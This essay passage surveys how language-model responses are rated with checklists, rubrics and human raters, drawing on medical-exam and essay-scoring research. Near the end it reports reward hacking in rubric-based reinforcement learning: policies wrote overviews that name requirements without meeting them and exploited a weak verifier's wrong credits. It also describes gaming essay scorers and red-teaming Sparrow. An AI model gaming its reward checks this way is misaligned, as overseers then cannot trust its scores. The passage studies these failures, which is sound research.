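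The researchers tested whether the labels mattered by using them to predict the quality ratings and comparisons given by the students who had held the conversations. Labels for empathy, relevance and consistency were good predictors, and labels for violations of common sense were among the best. Together, the labels explained more of the variation in quality than any other method did. Labels for factual knowledge and factual errors predicted quality poorly. As in Hosking and colleagues' study, raters may have missed the errors or not minded them.

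For each question, the study also counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots differed significantly at the 5% level, using the same number of conversations for each method. The table shows the average count per question for each method.

| Method | Chatbot pairs told apart, out of 6 | Median time | Estimated cost for 400 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 yes/no labels for every turn | 3.3 | 25.6 minutes | $3,414 |
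| 1–5 ratings of every turn | 3.3 | 19.9 minutes | $2,658 |
| 1–5 ratings of whole conversations | 2.3 | 2.8 minutes | $374 |
| Comparisons of whole conversations | 0.8 | 4.4 minutes per pair | $290 |

On average, the yes/no labels distinguished the chatbots no better than numerical ratings of every turn did. Much of their advantage over the two cheap methods may therefore come from looking at each turn rather than from asking about behaviour. But individual labels varied widely in how many of the six pairs of chatbots they separated. The label for factual errors separated all six, while turn-level ratings of informativeness separated four and comparisons of informativeness separated one. The antisocial label separated none, because the chatbots almost never insulted anyone.

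Finch and colleagues then selected a smaller set of labels that took annotators 15.2 minutes per conversation, less than the turn-level ratings but more than five times as long as rating the whole conversation. Checking facts cost the most. Annotators received $1.96 per conversation for the two factual labels and $0.44 for the antisocial one. The researchers concluded that rating whole conversations may still be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, and recommended the labels for finding a chatbot's particular strengths and weaknesses.

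The choice of labels is more dated than the method. In 2021, about 15% to 20% of chatbot responses violated common sense. Mendonça and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for similar faults in conversations between simulated users and newer open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. In languages other than German, it found problems with common sense, relevance, empathy, safety or intelligibility in fewer than 5% of whole conversations. GPT-4.1 may have missed some, but labels based on the faults of 2021 would now give a reward model few examples to learn from.

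### Two early uses in reward training

Sparrow (2022) combined questions about behaviour with ordinary preferences. In one task, raters picked the best of several responses. In another, they saw one of 23 rules, tried to make the chatbot break it, and said whether it had. The rules included "Do not make statements which are threatening" and a ban on claiming to have feelings or religious beliefs. Some covered false statements that raters might not otherwise penalise, such as a claim to have a body.

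Glaese and colleagues used data from the second task to train a reward model that predicts whether a rater would say a conversation breaks a particular rule. The model received the rule along with the conversation, so it could handle all 23 rules. They then used reinforcement learning to train Sparrow to give responses that raters would prefer and to avoid predicted violations. People who tried to make the trained Sparrow break a given rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

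That figure depends on the judgement of the people who probed Sparrow. Someone who has spent ten minutes trying to provoke a threat may be too ready to see one, or may be the best person to recognise it. Raters also disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, partly because they lacked the knowledge to judge and because some requirements were ambiguous. Glaese and colleagues used a tutorial and comprehension checks, but didn't expect these to remove all disagreement.

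Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked raters to mark where faults occurred. Raters read a question, some reference passages and one response, then highlighted any text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, or that the passages contradicted or didn't support. They also noted whether the response left out information. Raters judged facts against the passages, so they didn't have to rely on what they knew. They didn't have to check the facts in irrelevant text, which kept one bad sentence from counting twice.

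Two raters marked the same 300 examples. They seldom agreed on where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a clause was irrelevant or a sentence was wrong. The researchers therefore recorded irrelevance by clause, incorrect statements by sentence, and missing information for the whole response. The same group of workers agreed more on each type of error than on overall comparisons, which the researchers attribute to the error types' more concrete definitions.

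Each type of error then got its own reward model. The models for relevance and facts gave a reward at the end of each clause or sentence. In the friendly sunset answer, "Great question!" could lose points for relevance and the sentence about the cooling sun could lose points for accuracy, while the remark about dust and cloud would lose none. With a single score for the whole response, the language model has to learn from many examples which sentence lowered the score.

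In Wu and colleagues' tests, policies trained this way made fewer errors of every type than a policy trained on overall preferences. Both formats took raters about six minutes per question, but raters comparing responses read four in that time, while raters marking errors read only one. The policy was a small T5 model. The reference answers averaged 65 words, so marking spans in a long modern response would take considerably more work.

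A separate experiment on toxic language isolates the effect of locating errors from that of naming them, which the comparison with overall preferences could not do. The researchers used the same existing toxicity classifier to reward a GPT-2 model either once per response or after each sentence. They then sampled four responses per prompt and took the highest toxicity score, which averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with one reward per response and 0.081 with a reward per sentence. Locating a fault therefore helped training even when the definition of the fault stayed the same.

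### Where agreement falls

Newer studies report agreement for each item. Mendonça and colleagues asked professional annotators to mark eight kinds of problem in 100 conversations per language. The table gives alpha for the four languages that had two annotators: English, Chinese, French and Portuguese.

| Does the chatbot… | Average alpha | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|
| State something objectively false? | 0.80 | 0.74–0.84 |
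| Say anything harmful, offensive or threatening? | 0.65 | 0.55–0.82 |
| Lack common sense? | 0.56 | 0.42–0.66 |
| Write something hard to understand? | 0.51 | 0.33–1.00 |
| Fail to show empathy when it should? | 0.45 | 0.39–0.54 |
| Contradict itself or say things that don't follow? | 0.42 | 0.24–0.59 |
| Bring in unrelated content? | 0.35 | 0.26–0.45 |
| Repeat itself unnecessarily? | 0.34 | 0.28–0.40 |

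Agreement falls as the answer depends more on opinion. When Mendonça and colleagues interviewed several of the annotators, they traced the disagreements to personal opinion. But the order in the table doesn't match the amount of inference each item requires. Factual correctness comes first, even though it is an evaluative question, because "false" has a fairly settled meaning and annotators were free to look things up. Repetition looks countable but comes last, because the definition covers only repetition that adds nothing of value. Annotators had no common standard for that, so two who count the same repeated phrases can still disagree about whether the user needed the reminder.

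Much of this is not visible in raw percentages. The French annotators agreed about repetition in 97% of conversations, but their alpha was only 0.39 because so few conversations contained any. With so few cases, one or two different answers could also change alpha substantially, so small differences in the table mean little.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, by Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), also suggests that a shared standard matters. The study examined how language models answer when a user assigns them a role such as "cardiologist". A model wrote a short checklist of yes/no questions for each task, and three people and a model judge applied the checklists to 100 pairs of responses. Each person's agreement with the judge (kappa) was 0.76 to 0.78 on expert depth, 0.36 to 0.54 on whether the tone suited the task, and 0.06 to 0.51 on whether the style stayed consistent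 over a conversation.

These figures compare people with a model, but Ji and colleagues report that people also agreed poorly with one another on the two style questions. Their overall agreement was 0.62. Kappa was 0.77 to 0.83 for whether a response reflects its assigned role, even though that question sounds just as subjective as whether the tone is suitable. The researchers suggest that the role gave raters an explicit reference point. A team that needs an item about tone could likewise describe the intended audience, or show one response with the right tone and one without it.

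### Biases that remain

Specific questions don't remove the halo effect. The psychologist Edward Thorndike, who named it, reported in 1920 that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more strongly correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson tested the halo effect in a 1977 experiment. Students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who spoke English with a European accent and behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. Both groups denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version even thought his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

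If people can't detect how their overall impression of a response influences their ratings, telling raters to keep the criteria separate is unlikely to remove that influence. Giving each item to a different rater prevents one person's rating of empathy from affecting their rating of relevance, but each rater still forms an overall impression while reading. That impression has less influence on countable items, because a rater who dislikes a response can easily judge it condescending but is unlikely to report an apology that it doesn't contain.

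Raters also miss things. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) checked how often annotators flagged the same responses in the ABC-Eval conversations that two people had labelled, which contained 1,634 responses. The last column is the number of shared flags, calculated from the study's figures, divided by the average number of flags per annotator.

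| Label | Average flags per annotator | Flagged by both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | 122 | about 83 | 68% |
| Ignores the user | 170 | about 105 | 62% |
| Redundant | 129 | about 76 | 59% |
| Contradicts common sense | 333 | about 185 | 56% |
| Irrelevant | 261 | about 142 | 54% |
| Lacks empathy | 231 | about 119 | 52% |
| Contradicts the user | 151 | about 74 | 49% |
| Contradicts itself | 101 | about 45 | 44% |

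Self-contradiction has the lowest overlap, although two people who look at the same pair of statements should often agree on whether they conflict. Finding the pair is harder, because the annotator has to compare each response with everything the chatbot said earlier. If every flag was right and the two annotators missed contradictions independently, each would have caught 44% of them, which implies about 227 contradictions in total. The annotators flagged 157 between them, so neither would have caught the other 70 or so. If some flags were false alarms, the true total would be lower.

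When raters tend to miss a fault, such as a contradiction, a majority vote makes the problem worse by discarding the fault if only one rater found it. Having raters quote the two conflicting statements works better, because someone else can then confirm the contradiction without searching for it again.

Raters may also perceive the same behaviour but apply different thresholds for reporting it. Suppose two raters sense the same amount of condescension in every response, and responses are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 10. One rater answers "yes" above 4 and the other above 7. They flag 60% and 30% of responses, agree on 70% and have a kappa of only 0.44, although they would rank the responses identically. Showing raters examples close to the intended threshold can bring their thresholds closer together. Asking which of two responses is more condescending removes the need for a threshold,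 so these two raters would give the same answer.

A checklist can change what raters notice. In Hosking and colleagues' study, completing an error checklist changed the overall scores that raters gave afterwards. A list can also affect answers to its own items. A rater who reads "Is it condescending?" before every response may start to see condescension in ordinary explanations, and may pay less attention to faults that aren't on the list. To measure this, a team can give some raters the whole list and others a single item from it, then compare how often the two groups answer "yes" to the item they share.

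## Where behavioural items miss substance

Behavioural items can favour the worse of two responses even when raters answer every item correctly and no response was written to exploit the list. Each item measures a sign of quality, which a poor response can also show.

### Truth is not visible in the text

A user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. One response is "It opened in March 1932" and the other is "It opened in March 1923." Both are direct, specific and free of contradiction, so any item about the wording alone gets the same answer for each. A rater has to know the date or look it up to see that the second response is wrong. (Construction began in 1923.)

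Asking a model to quote its sources seems to let raters judge answers on subjects they don't know, because they can compare each claim with the quotation. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that answered questions from web pages and quoted the passage it had used. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported it. Answers met both conditions for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for longer explanations.

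The researchers also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and found that some answers met both conditions but were false. One of their examples is the answer that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, which the drink's slogan supports. A rater who marks that answer "supported" has applied the item correctly, because it measures only whether the quotation backs the claim.

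Later products had a more basic problem than GopherCite's, because their citations often didn't support what they said. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the citations of four search services that write their own answers. Only 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Current systems may cite more accurately than those of early 2023, but they would still have GopherCite's problem, because a model can quote a web page accurately when the page itself is wrong.

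### Features that do nothing, or belong elsewhere

Suppose a user asks for the original price of a jacket that costs £80 after a 20% discount. The rating item is "Does the response check its answer?"

Response A: "£96. To check: 20% of 80 is 16, and 80 + 16 = 96."

Response B: "£100. To check: 20% of 100 is 20, and 100 − 20 = 80."

Both responses pass because each contains a check. But a check is useful only if it can reveal an error, and A's repeats the faulty step that produced the answer. B's check works forward from the proposed price to the price on the label, so it would have exposed a wrong answer.

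Other features help in some conversations and hinder in others. If a tenant asks what to do about an eviction notice, "Which country are you in?" is a good reply, because eviction law varies by country. If someone asks how many millilitres there are in a litre, "What do you need this for?" only delays the answer. An item such as "Does it ask a clarifying question?" would score both replies the same.

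Items written for a single prompt avoid some of this. The eviction prompt can have an item about asking for the country, and the litre prompt doesn't need one. But if the tenant mentioned living in Scotland three messages earlier, that item rewards a question the user has already answered. A more general wording, "Does it ask for information that it needs and doesn't have?", covers all these cases. But the rater must then know what a good answer depends on, which for an eviction notice means knowing some housing law.

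### Sound parts in an unsound whole

Suppose two assistants each plan a day in an unfamiliar city. Both plans include a museum, a market and a viewpoint, give correct opening hours and stay within budget. One plan starts with the market, while the other schedules it for three in the afternoon, even though it correctly lists the market as closing at noon. Rating items that each ask about a single part of the plan get the same answers for both, so they miss this conflict.

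A designer can add the item "Does the plan reach each place while it is open?" This works for relations the designer thinks of, but the number of possible relations grows quickly as plans get longer. A plan with ten steps has 45 pairs that might clash, not counting problems that involve three or more steps.

Automated essay scoring is an extreme case of grading by parts, because the programs estimate a grade from measurable features that tend to accompany good writing. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) at the Educational Testing Service (ETS) tested how far these features could diverge from the quality of the writing. They told writing experts how ETS's e-rater program worked and invited them to write essays that it would score too high or too low. Two trained readers scored the same essays for comparison.

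The experts were better at getting e-rater to score essays too high than too low. In the best-known entry, the writer repeated the same text 37 times and received the top score. The study warned that e-rater could misjudge essays if an examination used it as the only scorer. Later versions flag essays with this kind of repetition, according to Powers and colleagues (2014).

Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used software, the BABEL Generator, to write grammatical nonsense that could fool essay-scoring systems. Perelman reports in *BABEL Generator* that its essays consistently received high scores on every scoring platform he tried, including e-rater. One essay scored 5.4 out of 6 on the writing program MY Access!, according to Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center says that e-rater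 gave higher scores in Perelman's tests for features including length, the number of paragraphs, and long or rare words.

ETS researchers responded by building a detector. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) reports that it can flag BABEL's essays without adversely affecting a large set of essays written in good faith, but acknowledges that BABEL is only one way to game a scoring program. Perelman replied in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no student could use BABEL in an examination. He had built it as a research tool to show that students could put the same features into any essay, however incoherent.

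Since all these essays were meant to deceive, they don't show how often an honest writer gets the wrong grade. Business Insider also mentions a 2012 study that found little difference between machine and human grades over large batches of essays. The two findings are compatible because long paragraphs and a wide vocabulary usually come with ideas in honest essays, so grades based on those features resemble a reader's grades. BABEL's essays have these features without the ideas and get nearly the same grades.

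Advocates of automated scoring originally relied on its close match with human graders. Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, points out that this evidence proved insufficient. Similarly, behavioural items that predict overall ratings in a pilot may be measuring quality, or features that happened to accompany quality in the pilot's responses. To find out which, a team can write a few worthless responses that pass every item, then check whether the list has any way to mark them down.

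### Experts who skip steps

Suppose a programmer asks why a loop over a list runs one time too many. One response explains what a loop is, suggests printing the counter at each pass, and eventually identifies the error. The other reads "Change <= to <, because the index starts at 0." A checklist with items for explaining the loop and suggesting a test will score the first response higher, though most programmers would prefer the second.

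Medical educators have argued about this problem since the 1990s. Many medical schools use objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs), in which candidates move between short stations and at each interview an actor playing a patient or carry out a procedure. Examiners score candidates with a checklist of actions, a global rating scale for how well they performed, or both.

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) is the most cited evidence against checklists. Fourteen medical students on clinical placements, 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians each did 15-minute interviews with two actors playing psychiatric patients. The physicians scored higher than both other groups on the global scales but lower than both on the checklists. The usual explanation is that experienced doctors recognise a pattern early and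 ask only the questions that could change the diagnosis, while students ask everything.

This explanation is less certain because the groups did not differ significantly in how often they reached the right diagnosis. The evidence that the physicians interviewed better therefore comes from the global ratings, where examiners may have given them credit for sounding experienced. But 14 people per group is too few to rule out a real difference in diagnosis.

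The checklists may have contained the wrong items, in which case a designer could replace them with behaviours typical of experts. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, looked for such behaviours in videotaped interviews by the same numbers of students, residents and physicians. They classified every utterance as a question, an empathic comment, a summary and so on. Questions made up 76% of the students' utterances and 67% of the physicians', but only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly between the groups. They concluded that the differences were subtle and "not amenable to counting and classification".

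Counting the questions someone asks can't reveal why they asked them. Heidi Chumley, in *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?* (2008), imagines two students who each see a patient with a headache and ask about nausea and changes in vision. The first asks because something the patient said suggested migraine, and the second because they ask every patient those questions. The checklist gives them equal credit, but a doctor watching the interviews could tell that the first student understands headaches better.

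Global ratings also did better in a test of surgical skill. In *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales* (1998), Regehr, MacRae and colleagues had 53 surgical residents perform operations on models at eight stations. Two surgeons scored each performance, one using a checklist and then a global scale, and the other using only a global scale.

Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training. Adding the same surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71%. Filling in the checklist first didn't make the global ratings more reliable or valid. Global scales had a similar advantage in predicting independent assessments of the finished operations, which makes it less likely that the result came from surgeons recognising senior residents and marking them generously.

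### What later studies found in favour of checklists

The case against checklists looked weaker once researchers had more studies to compare. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) found 45 studies that used both formats to assess the same skill in simulations, with 1,819 trainees in all. The table gives each format's average reliability, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

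| Consistency of scores | Checklists | Global scales |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between items on the same form | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Raters agreed about equally well with both formats. The advantage of global scales in the other two rows is harder to interpret. Items on a global scale may agree because skilled trainees are good at everything, or because one overall impression influences every rating (the halo effect). Ilgen and colleagues add that many checklists covered several abilities at once and that each station usually had its own list, which would both lower consistency.

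Checklist and global scores had an average correlation of 0.76. Given the reliabilities in the first row, two measures of exactly the same skill would correlate at only √(0.81 × 0.78), or about 0.79, if their errors were independent. This suggests that the two formats measured nearly the same thing, but in 39 of the 45 studies the same person filled in both forms, so a mistaken impression could have raised or lowered both scores together.

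Ilgen and colleagues suggest that checklists may require less rater training and give trainees more useful feedback. But each task needs its own separately validated checklist. Nearly all the studies covered technical skills such as surgery and endoscopy, where the correct actions are fairly settled, so the results may not extend to reasoning or communication.

Wood and Pugh (2019), in *Are rating scales really better than checklists*, tested a wider range of skills. They analysed three yearly examinations for internal medicine residents, with 27 stations in total and between 73 and 86 residents each year. Here too, the same examiner completed both forms. At 13 stations, scores rose with years of training equally on checklists and rating scales. At just one station, rating scores rose and checklist scores did not. Neither format showed any improvement with training at the three communication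 stations, so the study provides little evidence about the skill closest to writing a good reply.

Wood and Pugh suggest that one reason for the difference from the 1999 result is that designers had changed what they put on checklists. Older lists tended to cover everything a candidate could do, while newer ones concentrate on the features that matter in the case. The 1999 stations were also designed for students, so practising doctors may have had little chance to show what they knew.

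An experiment with 155 final-year medical students supports the first explanation. *Clinically discriminating checklists versus thoroughness checklists* (2014) compared long lists that rewarded thoroughness with short lists of items that help distinguish between diagnoses. The short lists separated strong students from weak ones better (average item discrimination of 0.42 against 0.28). The actors who filled in the lists were also more accurate with the short ones (kappa of 0.84 against 0.75). However, scores from the short lists generalised only slightly better (0.533 against 0.504). Because all the students were in the same year, the study also can't show whether short lists detect growing expertise.

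For the programmer's question, the equivalent change is to drop the items about explaining loops and keep "Does it identify the comparison that causes the extra pass?" Both responses pass that item, so the list no longer penalises the short response, but it doesn't favour that response either. A rater who values a quick answer would need another question to record that preference.

### Answers in a form nobody foresaw

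A user asks for a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The item writer expects a proof by induction, which starts with n = 1 and then shows that each case implies the next. The items are therefore "Does it prove the case n = 1?" and "Does it prove the step from n to n + 1?"

One response follows this pattern and passes both items. The other starts with an n × n square of dots and divides it into L-shaped layers around one corner. The layers contain 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 2n − 1 dots, and together they fill the square, so these numbers add up to n². This argument is complete, and many readers would find it clearer, but a strict rater has to fail it on both items.

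Adding the second proof to the list helps, but the list would still omit a third if someone found one. Having more people write the list may not help either. Chumley observes that experts vary enormously in how they handle the same patient, so a panel tends to keep only the items everyone agrees on. Many of these, such as asking when the symptoms began, require no knowledge of the particular illness.

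Chumley would reserve checklists for procedures with one best sequence, such as starting an intravenous line or preparing an aeroplane for take-off. Some language model tasks are like this, such as filling in a form or converting a file to a fixed format. But a request for advice or an explanation usually has many good answers that share few visible features.

A checklist can also give too little weight to an essential item. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals*, an article on dental examinations, raises the concern that candidates can collect many marks, miss something essential and still pass. The checklists in Ilgen and colleagues' review had 19 items on average. If 19 items count equally, a candidate who omits only the essential one scores 95%.

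### Asking about the substance

Some items can move closer to the quality they stand for if the question asks what the feature accomplishes.

| Item | Substance it stands for | How they come apart | Better question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cite a source? | The claim has good grounds | The quotation is accurate but the source is wrong or out of date | Does the cited passage support the claim, and is the source one that a specialist would trust on this point? |
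| Does it state uncertainty? | Confidence matches the evidence | The response hedges everything, including settled facts | Does it hedge the doubtful claims and state the well-established ones plainly? |
| Does it show its steps? | The reader can follow and check the reasoning | The steps are tidy, but the answer doesn't follow from them | Does each step follow from what came before, and does the answer follow from the last step? |
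| Does it express empathy? | The response takes the user's situation into account | A sympathetic phrase precedes advice that ignores what the user said | Does the advice fit what this user said about their situation? |

Suppose a user writes, "My dog died last week and I can't face clearing out her bed. Should I just throw it away?" One response is "I'm so sorry for your loss. Most pet beds can go in general waste." The other is "You don't have to decide this week. You could put the bed in a cupboard and come back to it when you feel ready." The first passes the original item about empathy, but a strict rater might fail the second because it doesn't express sympathy. Only the second would pass under the better question, because it deals with the user's reluctance.

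Questions that assess substance all demand more of the rater than behavioural items do. Anyone can spot a citation, but judging the source takes knowledge of the field. Behavioural items remain useful for identifying which responses need the harder check, because a response with no citation has no source to judge.

A question about a single response can't measure whether a model's uncertainty is well calibrated, even if the rater is well informed, because calibration is a property of the model's answers as a group. If a model calls a claim "probably true" and the claim turns out to be false, the model may still have chosen the right word. To check, a team would need to collect many claims that the model labelled this way and count how many were true. The model was too cautious if 990 out of 1,000 were true, and too confident if only 500 were.

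### When an overall judgement does no better

A rater who answers "Which is better?" can consider everything the items miss in these examples, but only if they recognise it. Someone who doesn't know when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened has no more reason to pick the response with the correct date, 1932, when giving an overall judgement than when answering a list of behavioural items.

The medical studies can mislead here because most of their raters were physicians. Regehr and colleagues recommend global scales "administered by experts", and their raters were qualified surgeons. Many of the people who rate language models are crowd workers judging subjects they haven't studied. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, such workers reported far fewer factual errors in assertive answers than the researchers found. Liu, Zhang and Liang found that answers people considered more useful often had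 more unsupported statements or inaccurate citations, so an overall preference rating would have favoured the less well-supported answers.

Some behavioural items do capture substance, because someone checks the facts before the rater answers. The item writer can look up the bridge's opening date once and ask, "Does it give 1932 as the year?" Every rater can then judge whether the answer is true just by reading it. Raters can also check facts themselves, as they did for ABC-Eval's label for factual errors, but this takes more work and covers only the claims they can verify.

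Writing the correct answer into an item works when that answer is known in advance and has only one form. The picture proof of the sum of odd numbers needs a rater who knows enough mathematics to follow an unfamiliar argument, whether the question is "Which is better?" or "Is the proof valid?"

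## Turning item answers into a reward, and how models exploit it

The scoring rule that turns yes/no answers into a reward also determines which shortcuts pay.

Most recent projects start from a rubric, a weighted list of behavioural items called criteria, often written for one prompt. A verifier, far more often a language model than a person, decides whether a response meets each criterion.

### How easy criteria pay for a missed one

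The usual scoring rule is a weighted sum:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

For example, a user might report crushing chest pain and ask what to do. The essential criterion, with a weight of 5, is that the response tells the user to call an ambulance now. Five easier criteria have a weight of 2 each: tell the user to stop any activity, tell them to unlock the front door, list possible causes, recommend a later check-up, and use headings.

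| Response | Weight earned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all five easy criteria but never mentions an ambulance | 10 of 15 | 0.67 |
| Tells the user to call an ambulance and stop any activity | 7 of 15 | 0.47 |

The response that could kill the user scores higher. The essential criterion needs a weight above 10 to guarantee that the easy criteria can't outweigh it, even combined. This doesn't scale well. With ten criteria in strict order of priority, each needs more weight than all the lower ones combined. The smallest whole-number weights that work are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, which leaves the last criterion worth about a thousandth of the reward.

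Training makes the problem worse because a weighted sum gives the same reward for meeting any two criteria of equal weight, even if one is much harder to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a reminder to stay hydrated and a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care. If both have the same weight, the policy gains as much from the reminder, which it can already write, as from the decision, which it often gets wrong.

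### Fitted weights, required groups and one score for the list

A team can fit the weights to examples instead of choosing them by hand. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) did this for refusals. It used rules to rank possible responses to a request. In a simplified rule for requests that the model should refuse outright, a short apology with a statement of inability scores 7, each unwanted quality, such as judgemental language, subtracts a point, and any response with disallowed content scores 1. The team then fitted the weights of a safety reward that used only such features, so that adding it to an existing helpfulness reward would reproduce the rankings.

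Fitting to the rankings takes the other reward into account. If the helpfulness reward scores a harmful answer 3 points above a refusal, the safety reward must favor the refusal by more than 3 points for it to rank higher, and fitting will adjust for this. But the fitted reward is still a sum, so a response's merits can offset the penalty for disallowed content. A sum can follow the rule that disallowed content always gets the lowest score only if the weight on disallowed content is large enough to outweigh all the merits a response might have.

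With required groups, a response can't make up for a missed criterion by meeting others in the same group. It earns a group's full weight if it meets all the group's criteria, and nothing otherwise. In the chest pain rubric, calling an ambulance, unlocking the door and stopping activity could form an emergency group worth 9 points, and the other three criteria a group worth 6. The response that omits the ambulance now scores 6/15, and one that meets only the three emergency criteria scores 9/15.

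Grouping also changes how much reward the policy gains by improving on each criterion. Suppose the policy mentions the ambulance in 10% of its responses and meets each of the other two emergency criteria in 90%, independently of one another. Under the weighted sum, raising the ambulance rate by one percentage point increases the average reward 2.5 times as much as raising either of the other rates by one point. With the group, it increases the average reward nine times as much, because the other two criteria are usually met already and the ambulance is usually missing.

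The drawback is that a response that misses one criterion in a group gets no credit for the others. The response that mentioned the ambulance and stopping activity, but not the front door, falls from 7/15 to zero. A group should therefore contain only criteria that must be met together.

The third option is for the verifier to read the whole rubric and give the response one score. A sensible verifier will fail an answer that leaves out the ambulance, regardless of its headings. However, nobody can trace the score back to a criterion, and this method may bring back the biases of overall judgements.

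*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compared this method with the weighted sum. Its instructions for the model that writes the rubrics define four categories of criteria: essential, important, optional and pitfall. A criterion is essential if its "omission invalidates the response". A weighted sum is inconsistent with that definition, since an omission lowers the score only by the criterion's share of the total.

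### What rubric rewards have achieved

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, the fitted reward scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with not refusing harmless requests, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety feedback. Refusals suit this approach unusually well because a company can decide in advance what a good refusal looks like.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) covered instructions of all kinds. A model wrote a checklist for each instruction, and model judges and small checking programs scored responses on every item. The researchers wanted each item to be objective and to address one aspect of quality. In a blind comparison, GPT-4o rated checklists as closer to this goal when the model writing them could see some candidate responses as well as the instruction.

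Training on the checklists improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by 4 points on FollowBench, 6 on InFoBench and 3 on Arena-Hard. Of the methods in the study, which included training with ready-made reward models, only checklist training improved the model on all five benchmarks. FollowBench and InFoBench test whether a response meets stated requirements, so they favour a policy trained on checklists. The smaller gain on Arena-Hard, where a model compares whole responses, is better evidence of general improvement.

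*Rubrics as Rewards* had a model write each rubric from a question and a reference answer. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, its best method had a relative advantage of roughly 30% over a judge that graded responses on a numerical scale. Some of that advantage probably came from the reference answers, which the judge had not seen. The study claims only that rubrics matched or surpassed rewards based directly on reference answers.

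*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* later compared rubric training with another baseline. Training Qwen3-4B with weighted-sum rubrics raised its average on seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6, while training it only to imitate the example responses that came with the rubrics raised the average to 45.0.

In all these studies, models answered the items during training. The results therefore show that items can work as a reward when a model answers them, but give little evidence of how well human raters would do. A person might catch errors that a model misses, but could not answer the items fast enough. One medical training run described below needed about 26 million yes/no answers, for about a million responses with some 26 criteria each.

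### When the verifier is wrong

In the early runs, policies trained to complete the checklist sometimes hacked the reward by writing a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. An overview can mention every requirement without fulfilling any of them.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far this exploitation goes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, using machine-generated rubrics from the RubricHub dataset. They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

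In each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same responses but did not affect the training reward. Any gap between the verifier's scores and the panel's must therefore come from their different verdicts.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the last check. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

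| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Newly credited criteria that were wrong, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Newly credited criteria that were wrong, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score at start, peak and end, medicine | 0.214, 0.293, 0.277 | 0.214, 0.319, 0.316 |

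The percentages in the third and fourth rows apply only to new credits, weighted by importance, not to all the verifier's verdicts. They would rise even without exploitation if the policy stopped making real improvements while the verifier's error rate stayed constant. But the other results suggest exploitation. The weak verifier's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, and the medical policy lost about a fifth of its gain on HealthBench, a test that used neither the verifier nor the panel. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise in wrong credits as the original seven-billion-parameter policy.

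The weak verifier looks less bad when checked against human experts. On a separate set of responses, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 score of 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. Macro-F1 measures accuracy, giving equal weight to passes and failures. But even a gap of a few points matters once the model being trained starts to exploit it.

GPT-5.4 then described the error in each of 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion. For example, it might tell the user to call an ambulance when the criterion also required a warning not to drive. In 34.6%, the verifier credited something the response only implied, as when "chest pain can be serious" was counted as advice to call an ambulance. In the remaining 29.4%, the verifier accepted something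 related but different, such as a suggestion to see a doctor soon.

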